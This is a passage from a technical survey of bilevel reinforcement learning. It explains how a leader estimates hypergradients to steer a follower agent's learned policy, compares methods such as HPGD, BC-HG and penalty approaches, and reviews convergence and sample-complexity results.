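At $t=0$, the starting probability $\rho_0(s_0)$ replaces $p$. Thoma and colleagues proved a version of this formula that also averages over several followers or outside circumstances such as the weather. They also give a more general formula for leaders whose objective is not a sum of rewards, but these leaders must know how their objective depends on each action probability.

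The reward change is the effect of $\theta$ on what the leader earns when behaviour is held fixed, such as the cost of a subsidy. The transition change is positive if the new configuration moves the process to states that are good for the leader more often. The direct term consists of these two changes and $\nabla_\theta\Phi_L$.

Suppose the leader in the warehouse loses 1 whenever the robot enters the picking area and earns nothing otherwise. A penalty on the robot affects the leader's payoff only by changing the robot's behavior, so the direct term is zero and a leader following the naive gradient has no reason to set a penalty. With $\beta=0.5$ and a penalty of 1, the influence term is 0.38, so raising the penalty by 0.1 makes the robot about four percentage points less likely to enter. A speed limit also has a direct term, because it delays deliveries even when the robot still takes the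 short route. If the leader also earns money from deliveries, this term can be negative while the influence term is positive.

The influence term contains both discount factors. The leader's $\gamma_L$ sets how much the follower's choice at step $t$ matters to the leader, while the follower's $\gamma_F$, inside $\nabla_\theta A_F$, sets how much a later change in the environment affects that choice. When $\gamma_F$ is low, the leader therefore gets little influence over the follower by changing rewards far in the future, even if $\gamma_L$ is high.

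### Three ways to estimate the influence term

The direct term is easier to estimate from records of the follower's behaviour than the influence term, which requires comparing $\theta$'s effect on the action taken with its effect on the alternatives. In three recent methods, each step of a trajectory contributes the product of a number that depends on the leader's reward and a gradient that depends on the follower's reward.

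| Method | Leader's factor | Follower's factor |
|---|---|---|
| HPGD | $Q_L(s,b)$ | $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)-\nabla_\theta V_F(s)$ |
| SoBiRL, as run in practice | the leader's score for the whole trajectory | $\nabla_\theta r_F(s,b)$ minus its average over the follower's actions |
| BC-HG | $Q_L(s,b)$ minus its average over the follower's actions | $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)$ |

Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), the method of Thoma and colleagues, estimates the follower's factor as the difference between the estimates from two runs. Both runs start in state $s$. One begins with action $b$ and estimates $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)$, while the other begins with whatever action the follower chooses and estimates $\nabla_\theta V_F(s)$. Each run stops with probability $1-\gamma_F$ at each step, and every reward change up to then is added without discounting. A change $t$ steps away therefore enters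 the sum with probability $\gamma_F^{\,t}$, so a finite run gives an unbiased estimate of the infinite discounted sum.

HPGD gets both runs from an oracle that supplies trajectories from any state and first action. A simulator can provide these. In a real warehouse, someone would have to put the robot back at the junction with the same load and make it take a particular route, which the decentralised setting doesn't allow.

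A leader without an oracle can look for repeated visits to the same state in its records. Kudo and colleagues report that the published HPGD code works this way in a grid world. If the follower took the same action on every recorded visit to $s$, both averages in the subtraction cover the same runs, so their difference is exactly zero and the leader is left with the naive gradient for that state. This happens most often when $\beta$ is small, because the follower then rarely varies its choice. In a continuous state space, exact repeats hardly ever occur, so the HPGD code instead trains a neural network to predict $\nabla_\theta V_F$. The network needs one output for each setting in $\theta$, so the learning task grows with the number of settings.

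SoBiRL (soft bilevel reinforcement learning), by Yang and colleagues, applies only to leaders that change rewards. It allows many leader objectives, including scores that compare several whole trajectories. One application is learning from human feedback, where the leader adjusts a reward model to predict which of two trajectories a person prefers. The theory uses the full sums for $\nabla_\theta Q_F$ and $\nabla_\theta V_F$, and the sampled version again assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action.

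In their experiments with neural networks, however, Yang and colleagues kept only the first step of each sum. This removes the need for extra trajectories, because the leader knows how its settings change the immediate reward, but it misses delayed effects. Suppose the penalty in the warehouse falls on the third move of the short route instead of the first. Raising it by 1 lowers the value of that route at the junction by 0.81. The one-step version estimates zero influence even though the penalty works, because the immediate reward at the junction has not changed and the robot no longer has a choice at the third move.

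### Moving the average from the follower to the leader

Kudo and colleagues keep the full sum for $\nabla_\theta Q_F$ and remove the need for $\nabla_\theta V_F$. Their method is called Boltzmann Covariance HyperGradient (BC-HG), after the algebraic identity behind it. Fix a state $s$ and let $\mathbb{E}_b$ be the average over the follower's actions there. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_b\big[Q_L\,\nabla_\theta A_F\big]
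&=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[Q_L\big(\nabla_\theta Q_F-\mathbb{E}_b[\nabla_\theta Q_F]\big)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_b\big[Q_L\,\nabla_\theta Q_F\big]-\mathbb{E}_b[Q_L]\;\mathbb{E}_b[\nabla_\theta Q_F]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\big(Q_L-\mathbb{E}_b[Q_L]\big)\nabla_\theta Q_F\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation begins by writing $\nabla_\theta V_F$ as the average of $\nabla_\theta Q_F$, which is where the Boltzmann policy comes in. Multiplying out gives the covariance between $Q_L$ and $\nabla_\theta Q_F$. A covariance is the same whichever of the two quantities one centres, so the last line centres the leader's value instead of the follower's gradient. Kudo and colleagues call the centred value the leader's *Benefit*:

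$$B_L(s,b)=Q_L(s,b)-\sum_{b'}g(b'\mid s)\,Q_L(s,b').$$

An action has a positive Benefit if it is better for the leader than the follower's average action in that state. The influence term becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_L^{\,t}\,B_L(s_t,b_t)\,\nabla_\theta Q_F(s_t,b_t)\right].$$

The leader gains by making actions with a positive Benefit more valuable to the follower and actions with a negative Benefit less valuable. In the two-action example, the Benefit is $1-P$ for B and $-P$ for A. The subsidy raises $Q_F$ by one for B and does not change it for A, so the influence term is again $P(1-P)/\beta$.

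HPGD requires the leader to average a gradient, with an entry for every setting, over actions that the follower may not have taken. BC-HG is more practical because the leader only has to average a single number, $Q_L$, which it can learn as a function of state and action and carry over from earlier rounds. The leader can then estimate $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)$ from the rest of the trajectory in which the follower took $b$. According to Kudo and colleagues, the published HPGD code already centres the leader's value too, a common way to reduce noise, so BC-HG's new step is to stop centring the follower's gradient.

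How much this helps depends on which action the leader changes. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.05$ and no subsidy, the follower takes B only 1.8% of the time, so about one in six batches of 100 choices contains no B at all. From such a batch, both methods estimate that a subsidy for B would have zero influence, because the batch contains no choice to which the subsidy would apply. For an equally large penalty on A, BC-HG estimates an influence of 0.36 from the choices of A alone, close to the true 0.35, provided the leader already knows from earlier rounds how much better B is for the leader. HPGD without an oracle still estimates zero.

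Leaving the follower's gradient uncentred can also add noise. Suppose a follower faces the same choice repeatedly, with $\gamma_F=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$ and $P=0.5$, and the leader raises the reward of both actions by 1. This does not affect behaviour, but it raises $Q_F$ by 10 for each action. In HPGD, the effects on the two runs cancel if the runs are long enough. In BC-HG, each choice of B contributes $+50$ and each choice of A contributes $-50$, which cancel only on average. The identity guarantees that the two methods have the same target, but not that BC-HG is always less noisy.

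### The algorithm step by step

BC-HG alternates between letting the follower learn and changing the configuration. One round goes as follows.

1. The leader sets the configuration, and the follower learns its best response with its own algorithm.
2. The leader records a batch of trajectories and reads the follower's policy $g$ and value function $V_F$.
3. It updates its *critic*, a running estimate of $Q_L$. After a step from $(s,b)$ to $(s',b')$ with reward $r_L$, it moves $Q_L(s,b)$ part of the way towards $r_L+\gamma_L Q_L(s',b')$.
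4. For each recorded state and action, it averages the critic over $g$ to get $V_L(s)$, and subtracts this from $Q_L(s,b)$ to get the Benefit.
5. It estimates $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)$ by adding up the discounted changes in the rest of the trajectory. If the same state and action occur several times, it averages the sums.
6. It estimates the direct term from the same records and adds the influence term.
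7. It moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the result, and the next round begins.

The leader has no access to the follower's learning algorithm and does not need to restart the environment from a chosen state, but it must wait for the follower to learn again in every round. The covariance identity adds no bias, but an inaccurate critic and trajectories that end early do. With $\gamma_F=0.99$, a sum that stops after 100 steps omits about 37% of the total discount weight.

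The leader must have the following information:

- the follower's best-response policy, its entropy weight $\beta$ and its discount factor $\gamma_F$;
- the follower's value function $V_F$, if the configuration affects transitions;
- the states, the follower's actions and the leader's own rewards along each trajectory;
- the derivatives of both reward functions, the transition probabilities and the starting distribution with respect to $\theta$.

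Kudo and colleagues assume a white-box follower, which gives the leader the follower's policy and value function. In the formula for $\nabla_\theta Q_F$, $V_F$ appears only in the term for the change in transitions, so a leader that changes only rewards does not need it. Such a leader needs only the policy, which it can estimate by counting the follower's actions, and the derivative of the reward, which it knows if it sets the penalties or subsidies itself. For a leader that changes transitions, and so does need $V_F$, Kusaka and colleagues estimate the follower's reward from its behaviour and use the estimate in the hypergradient.

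The leader needs the derivative of the transition probabilities, which limits the changes it can consider. In the heating and cooling test of Kudo and colleagues, the next temperature is a linear function of the current one plus normally distributed noise, so the leader can write down the derivative. A speed limit that gradually lowers the chance of advancing at each step is just as easy to handle. A new wall abruptly cuts the probability of a move to zero, where $\log p$ has no derivative, so the leader would have to compare the building with and without the wall directly.

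### When the leader acts in the environment

In a Markov game, $\theta$ affects the follower only through the leader's policy $f_\theta(a\mid s)$. Because the follower sees $a$ before it acts, its policy is $g(b\mid s,a)$, and the values and the Benefit depend on $a$ as well. Kudo and colleagues derive the hypergradient

$$\nabla_\theta J_L=\nabla_\theta\Phi_L+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_L^{\,t}\Big(Q_L(s_t,a_t,b_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,B_L(s_t,a_t,b_t)\,\nabla_\theta Q_F(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big)\right],$$

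where the Benefit subtracts the average of $Q_L(s,a,b)$ over the follower's responses to $a$, and

$$\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,a,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_F^{\,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;V_F(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

averaged over the trajectories that start in $s$ with the actions $a$ and $b$.

The direct term, which contains $Q_L$ and $\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta$, is the ordinary policy gradient, the standard rule for improving a policy in a fixed environment. The leader no longer needs the derivative of the transition probabilities, because it knows its own policy. But it always needs $V_F$, because it can affect the follower only by changing which states and actions the follower will meet.

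The sum for $\nabla_\theta Q_F$ starts at $t=1$ because the follower has already seen the leader's current action. Kudo and colleagues start it at $t=0$, but this does not change the hypergradient because the extra term is the same for every follower action and the Benefits average to zero.

The direct term includes how the follower responds to the action it has just seen, but not how its present choice depends on what it expects the leader to do later. Suppose both are robots, and the leader can give way at a crossing beyond the junction where the follower chooses its route. Giving way delays the leader, and the follower has already chosen its route by then, so the direct term is negative. The influence term adds the leader's gain from having made that route attractive to the follower.

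If the follower cannot see the leader's present action, the current step also affects its choice. Kudo and colleagues say the extension to this case is straightforward. The small one-round commitment game shows what the extension adds. For any fixed follower policy, the leader earns more as $p$ rises, and the direct term is $+1$ throughout. A leader that follows the naive gradient ends at $p=1$ and earns 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the influence term at $p=0.5$ is $-10$. A leader that starts at $p=0.5$ and follows the hypergradient in small steps lowers $p$ to the best commitment, about 0.32.

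Earlier methods for games either leave out the influence term or need more computation to calculate it. Kudo and colleagues describe one method that multiplies by an inverse Hessian and assumes the follower picks a single action without regard to the leader's action. Bi-AC treats each state as a one-round game and updates both players' values from that game's solution. This update is not guaranteed to converge to the best leader policy, or even to improve the current one.

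### Penalty methods

A leader can also avoid the hypergradient altogether. Shen and colleagues let it choose both $\theta$ and a trial policy $g$ for the follower, and subtract a penalty for every bit of reward that the follower would lose by adopting $g$:

$$\max_{\theta,\,g}\; J_L(\theta,g)-\kappa\Big(\max_{g'}J_F(\theta,g')-J_F(\theta,g)\Big).$$

The bracket is zero if $g$ is a best response and positive otherwise. The number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with penalties on the robot. For fixed $g$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

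$$\partial_\theta J_L(\theta,g)-\kappa\big(\partial_\theta J_F(\theta,g^*_\theta)-\partial_\theta J_F(\theta,g)\big).$$

It contains the best response but not its derivative, because a small change to the follower's policy at the follower's optimum does not affect the follower's own objective. $\nabla_\theta V_F$ simplified for the same reason.

The drawback is that the leader solves a slightly different problem, in which the follower may fall short of its best response in ways that favour the leader. Shen and colleagues prove that a large enough $\kappa$ keeps this shortfall below any chosen $\delta$. For the penalty above, $\kappa$ must grow in proportion to $1/\delta$. They also propose a *Bellman penalty*, which measures the shortfall state by state using the follower's optimal action values. With a regularised follower, this penalty only requires $\kappa$ to grow in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

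In the two-action example, the relaxation makes the best trial policy for a given subsidy $x$ exactly the policy the follower would adopt if the subsidy were $x+1/\kappa$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\kappa=10$, the leader chooses a subsidy of 0.36 and expects to earn 0.57. The real follower responds to the actual subsidy, so the leader earns 0.47, slightly less than the 0.48 available at the true optimum.

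The same relaxation can help the leader out of a bad starting point. If the leader optimises the trial policy before each step, its gradient is

$$-1+\frac{P(x+1/\kappa)-P(x)}{1/\kappa},$$

where $P(x)$ is the follower's true probability of taking B. The influence term has become a difference over a step of size $1/\kappa$ instead of a derivative. With $\beta=0.05$ and no subsidy, the exact hypergradient is $-0.65$ and the leader stays where it is. With $\kappa=10$ the penalty gradient is just above zero, and the leader climbs to a subsidy of 0.30 and earns 0.58, close to the best possible 0.60. With $\kappa=100$ the gradient is $-0.61$ and the leader is stuck again. A more accurate penalty therefore brings back the trap along with the original problem.

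In each round, the algorithm of Shen and colleagues finds a nearly optimal policy for the follower, uses it to calculate the gradient, and updates $\theta$ and the trial policy together, without waiting for the trial policy to settle. It therefore needs the follower's best response, as the hypergradient methods do. It also needs the outcomes that the trial policy would produce, though the real follower does not adopt that policy. A leader with a simulator can get them by running the trial policy in the simulator. In the decentralised setting, the leader would need a good enough model of the environment to calculate them.

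Penalty methods do not strictly require entropy regularisation. For the penalty on lost reward, Shen and colleagues require only that all of the follower's optimal policies give the same $\partial_\theta J_F$. This holds whenever the best response is unique, but it can fail at a tie. At a subsidy of 0.2, a strict follower in the two-action example is indifferent between A and B. A higher subsidy would raise its reward if it takes B and leave it unchanged if it takes A, so the penalty has no single gradient at 0.2, and the leader wants a subsidy near that value.

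## What the convergence proofs guarantee, and what lack of control costs

A hypergradient gives the leader a direction for its next move. In practice the leader makes many moves, each based on a noisy estimate and a follower that has not quite finished learning, and it needs to know whether and where they converge. For a leader outside the follower's training, the most relevant theorem is the one Thoma and colleagues proved for HPGD, their method of estimating the hypergradient from samples.

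### The theorem for HPGD

Suppose the leader makes $T$ updates with step size $\alpha$ and then picks one of the configurations it visited at random. Call this configuration $\hat\theta$, and let $\delta$ measure how far the follower is from its best response when the leader observes it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J_L(\hat\theta)\big\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha T}+\delta+\alpha\right),$$

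where the $O$ hides constants that do not depend on $\alpha$, $T$ or $\delta$.

The term $1/(\alpha T)$ comes from the gap between the leader's starting payoff and the best possible one. A small step along the hypergradient improves the payoff by roughly $\alpha$ times the squared hypergradient, and the total improvement cannot exceed this gap, so the hypergradient cannot stay large for long. The term $\delta$ is the bias from observing a follower that has not reached its best response. The last term, $\alpha$, comes from sampling noise, which adds more error when the steps are longer.

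All three terms have to shrink together. Ignoring constants, $\alpha=0.01$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ give a bound of 0.03. Quadrupling $T$ alone only lowers it to 0.0225, because the other two terms don't change. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so does the whole bound. To halve the typical size of the hypergradient, which means quartering its square, the leader needs 16 times as many updates and a follower four times as close to its best response. Thoma and colleagues point out that this number of updates matches a known lower bound for methods that climb a smooth function using noisy gradients.

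The step size also has an upper limit, which falls as the curvature of the leader's payoff rises. In the two-action example, the curvature peaks at about $0.096/\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ cuts the largest safe step to a quarter.

A small hypergradient means that $\hat\theta$ is close to a *stationary point*, where small changes have no first-order effect on the leader's payoff. This point may be the best configuration, a local peak or the bottom of a valley. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.05$, the hypergradient is zero both at the best subsidy and at the bottom of the valley, where the leader's payoff is slightly negative. The bound does not rule out ending at the bottom of the valley, although small steps tend to lead away from it. The bound also does not help a leader stuck at a subsidy of zero, where the hypergradient points towards subsidies that the rules forbid. Chen and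 colleagues had earlier proved convergence to the best configuration, but Thoma and colleagues note that this proof assumes the leader's loss is convex, which rules out such valleys.

### How close the follower must come

The theorem requires the follower to satisfy one condition under every configuration. If $g^\circ$ is the policy it has learned and $g^*$ is its best response, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s,b}\big|g^\circ(b\mid s)-g^*(b\mid s)\big|^2\Big]\le\delta^2,$$

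where the expectation covers the luck involved in training. The proof uses nothing else about how the follower learns. On average, the leader's estimate equals the hypergradient formula evaluated at $g^\circ$ instead of $g^*$. The formula varies smoothly with the policy, so the resulting error is at most a constant times $\delta$. Two followers that reach the same policy by different algorithms give the leader the same estimate.

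The leader can therefore ignore the learning algorithm, but the theorem assumes the leader has access to HPGD's oracle, so it does not cover a leader that has only its own records.

The condition applies to the follower's largest error over all states, including those it rarely visits, so a robot that has learned good routes but has hardly explored the far end of the warehouse could fail to meet it. The error is also measured against a best response defined as the Boltzmann policy for the $\beta$ that the leader assumes. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.1$ and a subsidy of 0.41, the Boltzmann follower takes B 89% of the time, while a strict follower always takes it. For a strict follower, $\delta$ is therefore at least 0.11 however long it trains, and further updates by the leader cannot remove the resulting error.

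The constants can also be enormous. When the configuration affects transitions, the bound on the bias contains the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the best response assigns to any action, and the proof assumes that $\delta$ is less than half that probability. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, two actions, $\gamma_F=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the proof's general lower bound on this probability is about $10^{-90}$. The actual probability can be far larger, but the theorem is still better evidence of how errors scale than of how many updates a real leader would need.

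Thoma and colleagues show that four standard algorithms meet the condition:

| Follower's algorithm | Steps needed to come within δ | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value iteration | order log(1/δ) | known rewards and transition probabilities |
| Natural policy gradient | order log(1/δ) | exact gradients |
| Soft Q-learning | order log(1/δ)/δ² | the follower keeps trying every action in every state |
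| Ordinary policy gradient | no rate, only eventual convergence | a softmax policy |

Each round of soft value iteration, the repeated calculation used to prove that the best response is unique, multiplies the error by $\gamma_F$. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much the step changes the action probabilities. At the largest permitted step size, its error shrinks by the same factor.

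A robot that learns by trial and error has neither exact gradients nor a table of transition probabilities. Soft Q-learning, which adjusts one action value after each move, is closer to how such a robot learns, but it is much slower. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of steps by about 200. The proof covers a follower that stores a separate value for each state and action and lowers its learning rate on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't cover one that learns with a neural network.

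To bring the expected squared hypergradient down to $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ leader updates and a $\delta$ of about $\varepsilon$. Soft Q-learning needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps per update to reach that $\delta$. Multiplying the two gives a total of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ steps, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The bound assumes that the follower starts afresh at each update, but a follower that keeps what it learned under the previous configuration may need fewer steps.

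### What the leader saves by directing the training

Thoma and colleagues also calculate how many training steps the leader could save if it controlled when training stops. Soft Q-learning takes about $k\,2^k$ steps to bring the follower's expected squared distance from its best response down to $2^{-k}$. If the leader sets a target $K$ and waits for that distance to reach $2^{-K}$, each estimate takes about $K\,2^K$ steps and has a bias of order $2^{-K/2}$.

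A leader with control can use *randomly truncated* soft Q-learning. It sets checkpoints at about $k\,2^k$ steps for $k=1,2,\dots,K$. Before each round it draws a $k$ below $K$ at random, with probability $p_k$ roughly $2^{-k}$, and stops the follower at checkpoint $k+1$. Write $D_k$ for the hypergradient estimate from the follower's policy at checkpoint $k$. The leader then uses

$$D_1+\frac{D_{k+1}-D_k}{p_k}.$$

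Dividing by $p_k$ makes up for the rarity of the long runs, so on average the differences add up to $D_K-D_1$. The estimate therefore has the same bias as if the follower had trained to checkpoint $K$, but the average training is much shorter, on the order of $K^2$ steps. Reaching checkpoint $k$ takes about $k\,2^k$ steps but happens with a probability of about $2^{-k}$, so each $k$ adds about $k$ steps to the average.

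The estimate has more variance because a difference that the leader draws once in 500 rounds is multiplied by 500. To keep the variance at order $K$, the leader has to average about $2^k$ trajectories at each of the two later checkpoints, use the same first action at both, and correct for the change in that action's probability.

For $K=10$, with every constant set to one, the comparison looks like this:

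| | Follower trains undisturbed | Leader stops training at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the estimate | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |
| Follower's learning steps per estimate | 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 | 10² = 100 |
| Variance of the estimate | 1 | 10 |
| Learning steps for a variance of 1 | 10,240 | 1,000 |

The leader with control needs about a hundredth of the learning steps per estimate, or a tenth once it averages ten estimates to remove the extra variance. At $K=4$ the same calculation gives 64 steps with or without control. The true constants differ between the columns and could move that break-even point a long way. In the warehouse, the designer would have to interrupt the robots at random moments, usually early in their training, and sample the behaviour of half-trained policies, which the decentralised setting rules out.

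The comparison also assumes that the leader takes only one estimate after each round of undisturbed training. A leader with no control over the training can instead observe the trained follower for longer and average $B$ estimates, which divides the sampling noise by $B$ and requires only one round of learning. The follower's error also matters less than the theorem suggests. The theorem's proof multiplies the bias by a fixed bound on the gradient, which leaves a term of order $\delta$, whereas the usual argument for biased gradients leaves $\delta^2$. The proof in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* starts from an inequality of the latter kind.

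With both changes, about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough, each with about $1/\varepsilon$ steps of soft Q-learning and $1/\varepsilon$ estimates. The total falls from $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ to $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-2})$, the same as with random stopping. The gap between $2^K$ and $K$ therefore applies to a single estimate. Over the whole search, a leader without control may need little more total experience, as long as it can watch the follower long enough between changes and still has the oracle.

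### Faster rates for leaders with more control

Later papers count *samples*, the environment steps the whole procedure uses before the expected squared hypergradient falls to $\varepsilon$. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ for a penalty method. This result allows continuous states and actions, whereas the HPGD theorem requires finitely many states.

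The algorithm trains two policies in each round. One maximises the follower's objective, and the other maximises the follower's objective minus $\sigma$ times the leader's loss. The difference between the two gradients, divided by $\sigma$, replaces the influence term. A smaller $\sigma$ makes this approximation more accurate but magnifies the noise. The squared error has a part of order $\sigma^2$ and, with $B$ samples, a part of order $1/(\sigma^2B)$. Reducing both to $\varepsilon$ requires $\sigma^2=\varepsilon$ and $B=\varepsilon^{-2}$, and the leader has to make about $1/\varepsilon$ updates.

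Two papers from 2026 avoid this trade-off and reach $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-2})$. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* introduces Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), which uses the Boltzmann formula for the hypergradient and so has no $\sigma$, which means batches of about $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough. Some error remains however many samples the leader collects, because the neural networks may be unable to represent the follower's values or its Boltzmann policy exactly. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) keeps the comparison between two policies but evaluates both on the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels in the difference.

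The first two of these results rely on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*. For a loss $h$ with minimum $h^*$, it requires that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h\|^2\ge\mu\,(h-h^*)$$

for some $\mu>0$. A learner far from its optimum then always has a steep slope to follow and cannot get stuck. The 2025 paper assumes this for the mixture of the two objectives, while AHO assumes it only for the follower's own objective. Gaur and colleagues (2026) show that the condition can fail even when every action has positive probability and the critic can represent the values exactly. Their counterexample has a suboptimal policy at which the gradient is zero. They replace the condition with a sufficiently strong penalty for departing from a reference policy, and consider only policies near the starting one. Their guarantee therefore concerns the follower's best policy in that neighbourhood, which need not be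 its best overall.

None of the three results covers a follower that trains by itself. The 2025 algorithm uses the same procedure to train two policies, one of which partly serves the leader's objective, and no independent follower would learn that policy. The 2026 method of Gaur and colleagues also trains such a policy, and it updates the reward, the policies and the critics together, with a fixed ratio between their step sizes. AHO is the nearest to the decentralised setting, because the leader's update uses only the policy at the end of each round. Another learner that came equally close to its best response might work too, but the proof relies on AHO's own policy-gradient steps to establish that closeness. All three methods also change only rewards, so unlike HPGD, they don't cover the speed limit in the warehouse.

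### Followers with constraints or several best responses

A follower may also have to respect limits, such as a cap on how often a robot enters the picking area. The follower's best response may then no longer be unique, and it can shift abruptly when the configuration changes. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the leader's objective as its expected payoff from whatever policy a given learning algorithm returns, rather than from a best response. This objective is well defined even when there are several best responses.

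To differentiate this objective, they randomise the follower's training signals. If a reward $a$ lies between $-A$ and $A$, the follower instead receives

$$+2A\ \text{ with probability }\ \frac12+\frac{a}{4A},\qquad\text{and otherwise }\ -2A.$$

With $A=2$, a reward of 1 becomes $+4$ with probability 0.625 and $-4$ with probability 0.375, so the average is still 1. The configuration now affects training only through these probabilities. If the leader records the signals, it can calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would have altered the probability of those signals and weight the payoff accordingly, without differentiating any of the follower's updates.

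The number of samples needed is $\tilde O(\delta_\ell^{-6}\varepsilon^{-2})$, where $\delta_\ell$ is the follower's accuracy, measured by its lost reward and its violation of the constraints. When $\delta_\ell=\varepsilon$, this becomes $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-8})$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 256 times as many samples, compared with four times for AHO. Longer training uses more samples per run, makes the leader's objective more sharply curved and adds noise to the gradient estimate. Each effect contributes a factor of $\delta_\ell^{-2}$. Saxena and Aggarwal stress that this does not prove every method needs as many samples.

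Here too the leader runs the follower's training, starting from the same policy each time and using a simulator that can return to earlier states. The basic idea may still suit some independent followers, since a leader that hands out the rewards itself could randomise and record them without changing the learning algorithm. The proved sample bound would not carry over, because it depends on which algorithm the follower runs.

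| Result | Samples | Main condition on the follower | Who trains the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPGD with soft Q-learning | Õ(ε⁻⁴), from the theorem as stated | comes within δ of its best response | the follower itself |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | Õ(ε⁻³) | PL condition on the mixed objective | the leader's procedure |
| AHO | Õ(ε⁻²), plus a remaining error | PL condition on its own objective | the leader's procedure |
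| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | Õ(ε⁻²) | stays near a reference policy | the leader's procedure |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | Õ(ε⁻⁸) at equal accuracies | some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare | the leader's procedure |

### When both sides learn at once

In all of these methods except that of Gaur and colleagues (2026), the leader waits for a round of training before it changes the configuration. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a leader that never waits. The followers form a population so large that no single one has a noticeable effect, and the leader responds to the distribution of followers over states. The leader and a representative follower each update along their own gradient, and after $k$ updates the distance from a stationary point is of order $k^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. The follower doesn't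 need to know the leader's objective, but the proof fixes the step sizes for both sides, and the leader's must be the smallest.

This arrangement requires less cooperation than the others, but it works only under an assumption that Zeng and colleagues call gradient alignment. The leader updates its policy using the naive gradient, which treats the population's behaviour as fixed. Gradient alignment means that this gradient approximates the full one well enough. The assumption fails in the two-action example with $\beta=0.1$, because the two gradients have opposite signs when there is no subsidy.

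## Proved limits on what a leader can obtain

The convergence theorems describe how quickly a leader approaches a stationary point. They do not establish how much the leader could earn at the best configuration, or whether it could find that configuration in a reasonable time.

### Policies out of reach

Suppose the warehouse designer can set only one speed limit for the whole building, which turns every move into $k$ moves. At the junction, the short route is then worth $10\times 0.9^{3k-1}$ and the long route $10\times 0.9^{5k-1}$. The short route is worth more for every $k$, so no building-wide limit makes the long route optimal. Even a robot with an entropy bonus takes the long route less than half the time.

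*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) proves that a leader able to set a separate reward for every action in every state can make any deterministic policy optimal by any chosen margin $\varepsilon$, as long as the leader has no budget limit and every policy keeps visiting every state. The follower maximises its average reward per step, and the leader knows the environment but not the follower's algorithm. The paper studies an attacker who tampers with a learner's environment, but the conditions also apply to a well-meaning designer.

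With 20 states and four actions, the target policy has about a trillion rivals. Rakhsha and colleagues showed that the leader only has to check the 60 that differ from the target in a single state. Let $\rho$ be the target's average reward, and $\rho_{s,b}$ the average reward of the policy that takes action $b$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target. If that policy spends a fraction $\mu_{s,b}$ of its time in $s$, the leader can lower the reward for $b$ in $s$ by

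$$\chi(s,b)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho_{s,b}-\rho+\varepsilon}{\mu_{s,b}}\right\}.$$

This change lowers the rival's average reward by $\mu_{s,b}\,\chi(s,b)$, enough to put it $\varepsilon$ below the target, and leaves the target's own rewards the same. The largest $\chi$ is therefore an upper bound on the largest single change the leader has to make. The lower bound is the largest $\chi$ times $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the next states overlap between different states and actions. At $\alpha=0.1$, the upper bound is 20 times the lower bound.

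Changing transitions is less powerful than changing rewards. If the follower earns the same reward everywhere, every policy has the same average reward, and no change to the transitions can make one better. If all rewards lie within less than $\varepsilon$ of each other, no policy's average reward can exceed another's by $\varepsilon$. The most a leader can do to an unwanted action is make it lead to the worst state. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on this limit. For every action that needs changing, the target action's immediate reward plus the value of where it leads must exceed the unwanted action's immediate reward plus the value of the worst state by a certain margin. This margin grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the time the follower takes to travel between states under the target policy.

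Changes to rewards and changes to transitions were both tested on a chain of four states, where the target policy was always to move right. Changing rewards worked at every margin tried, though larger margins required larger changes. Changing transitions stopped working above a margin of 0.85. With 100 states, finding the best change took about 0.8 seconds for rewards and 157 seconds for transitions, because only the rewards problem is convex. Leaving the transitions for the target policy's own actions unchanged cut the 157 seconds to about one, but the changes could be much larger.

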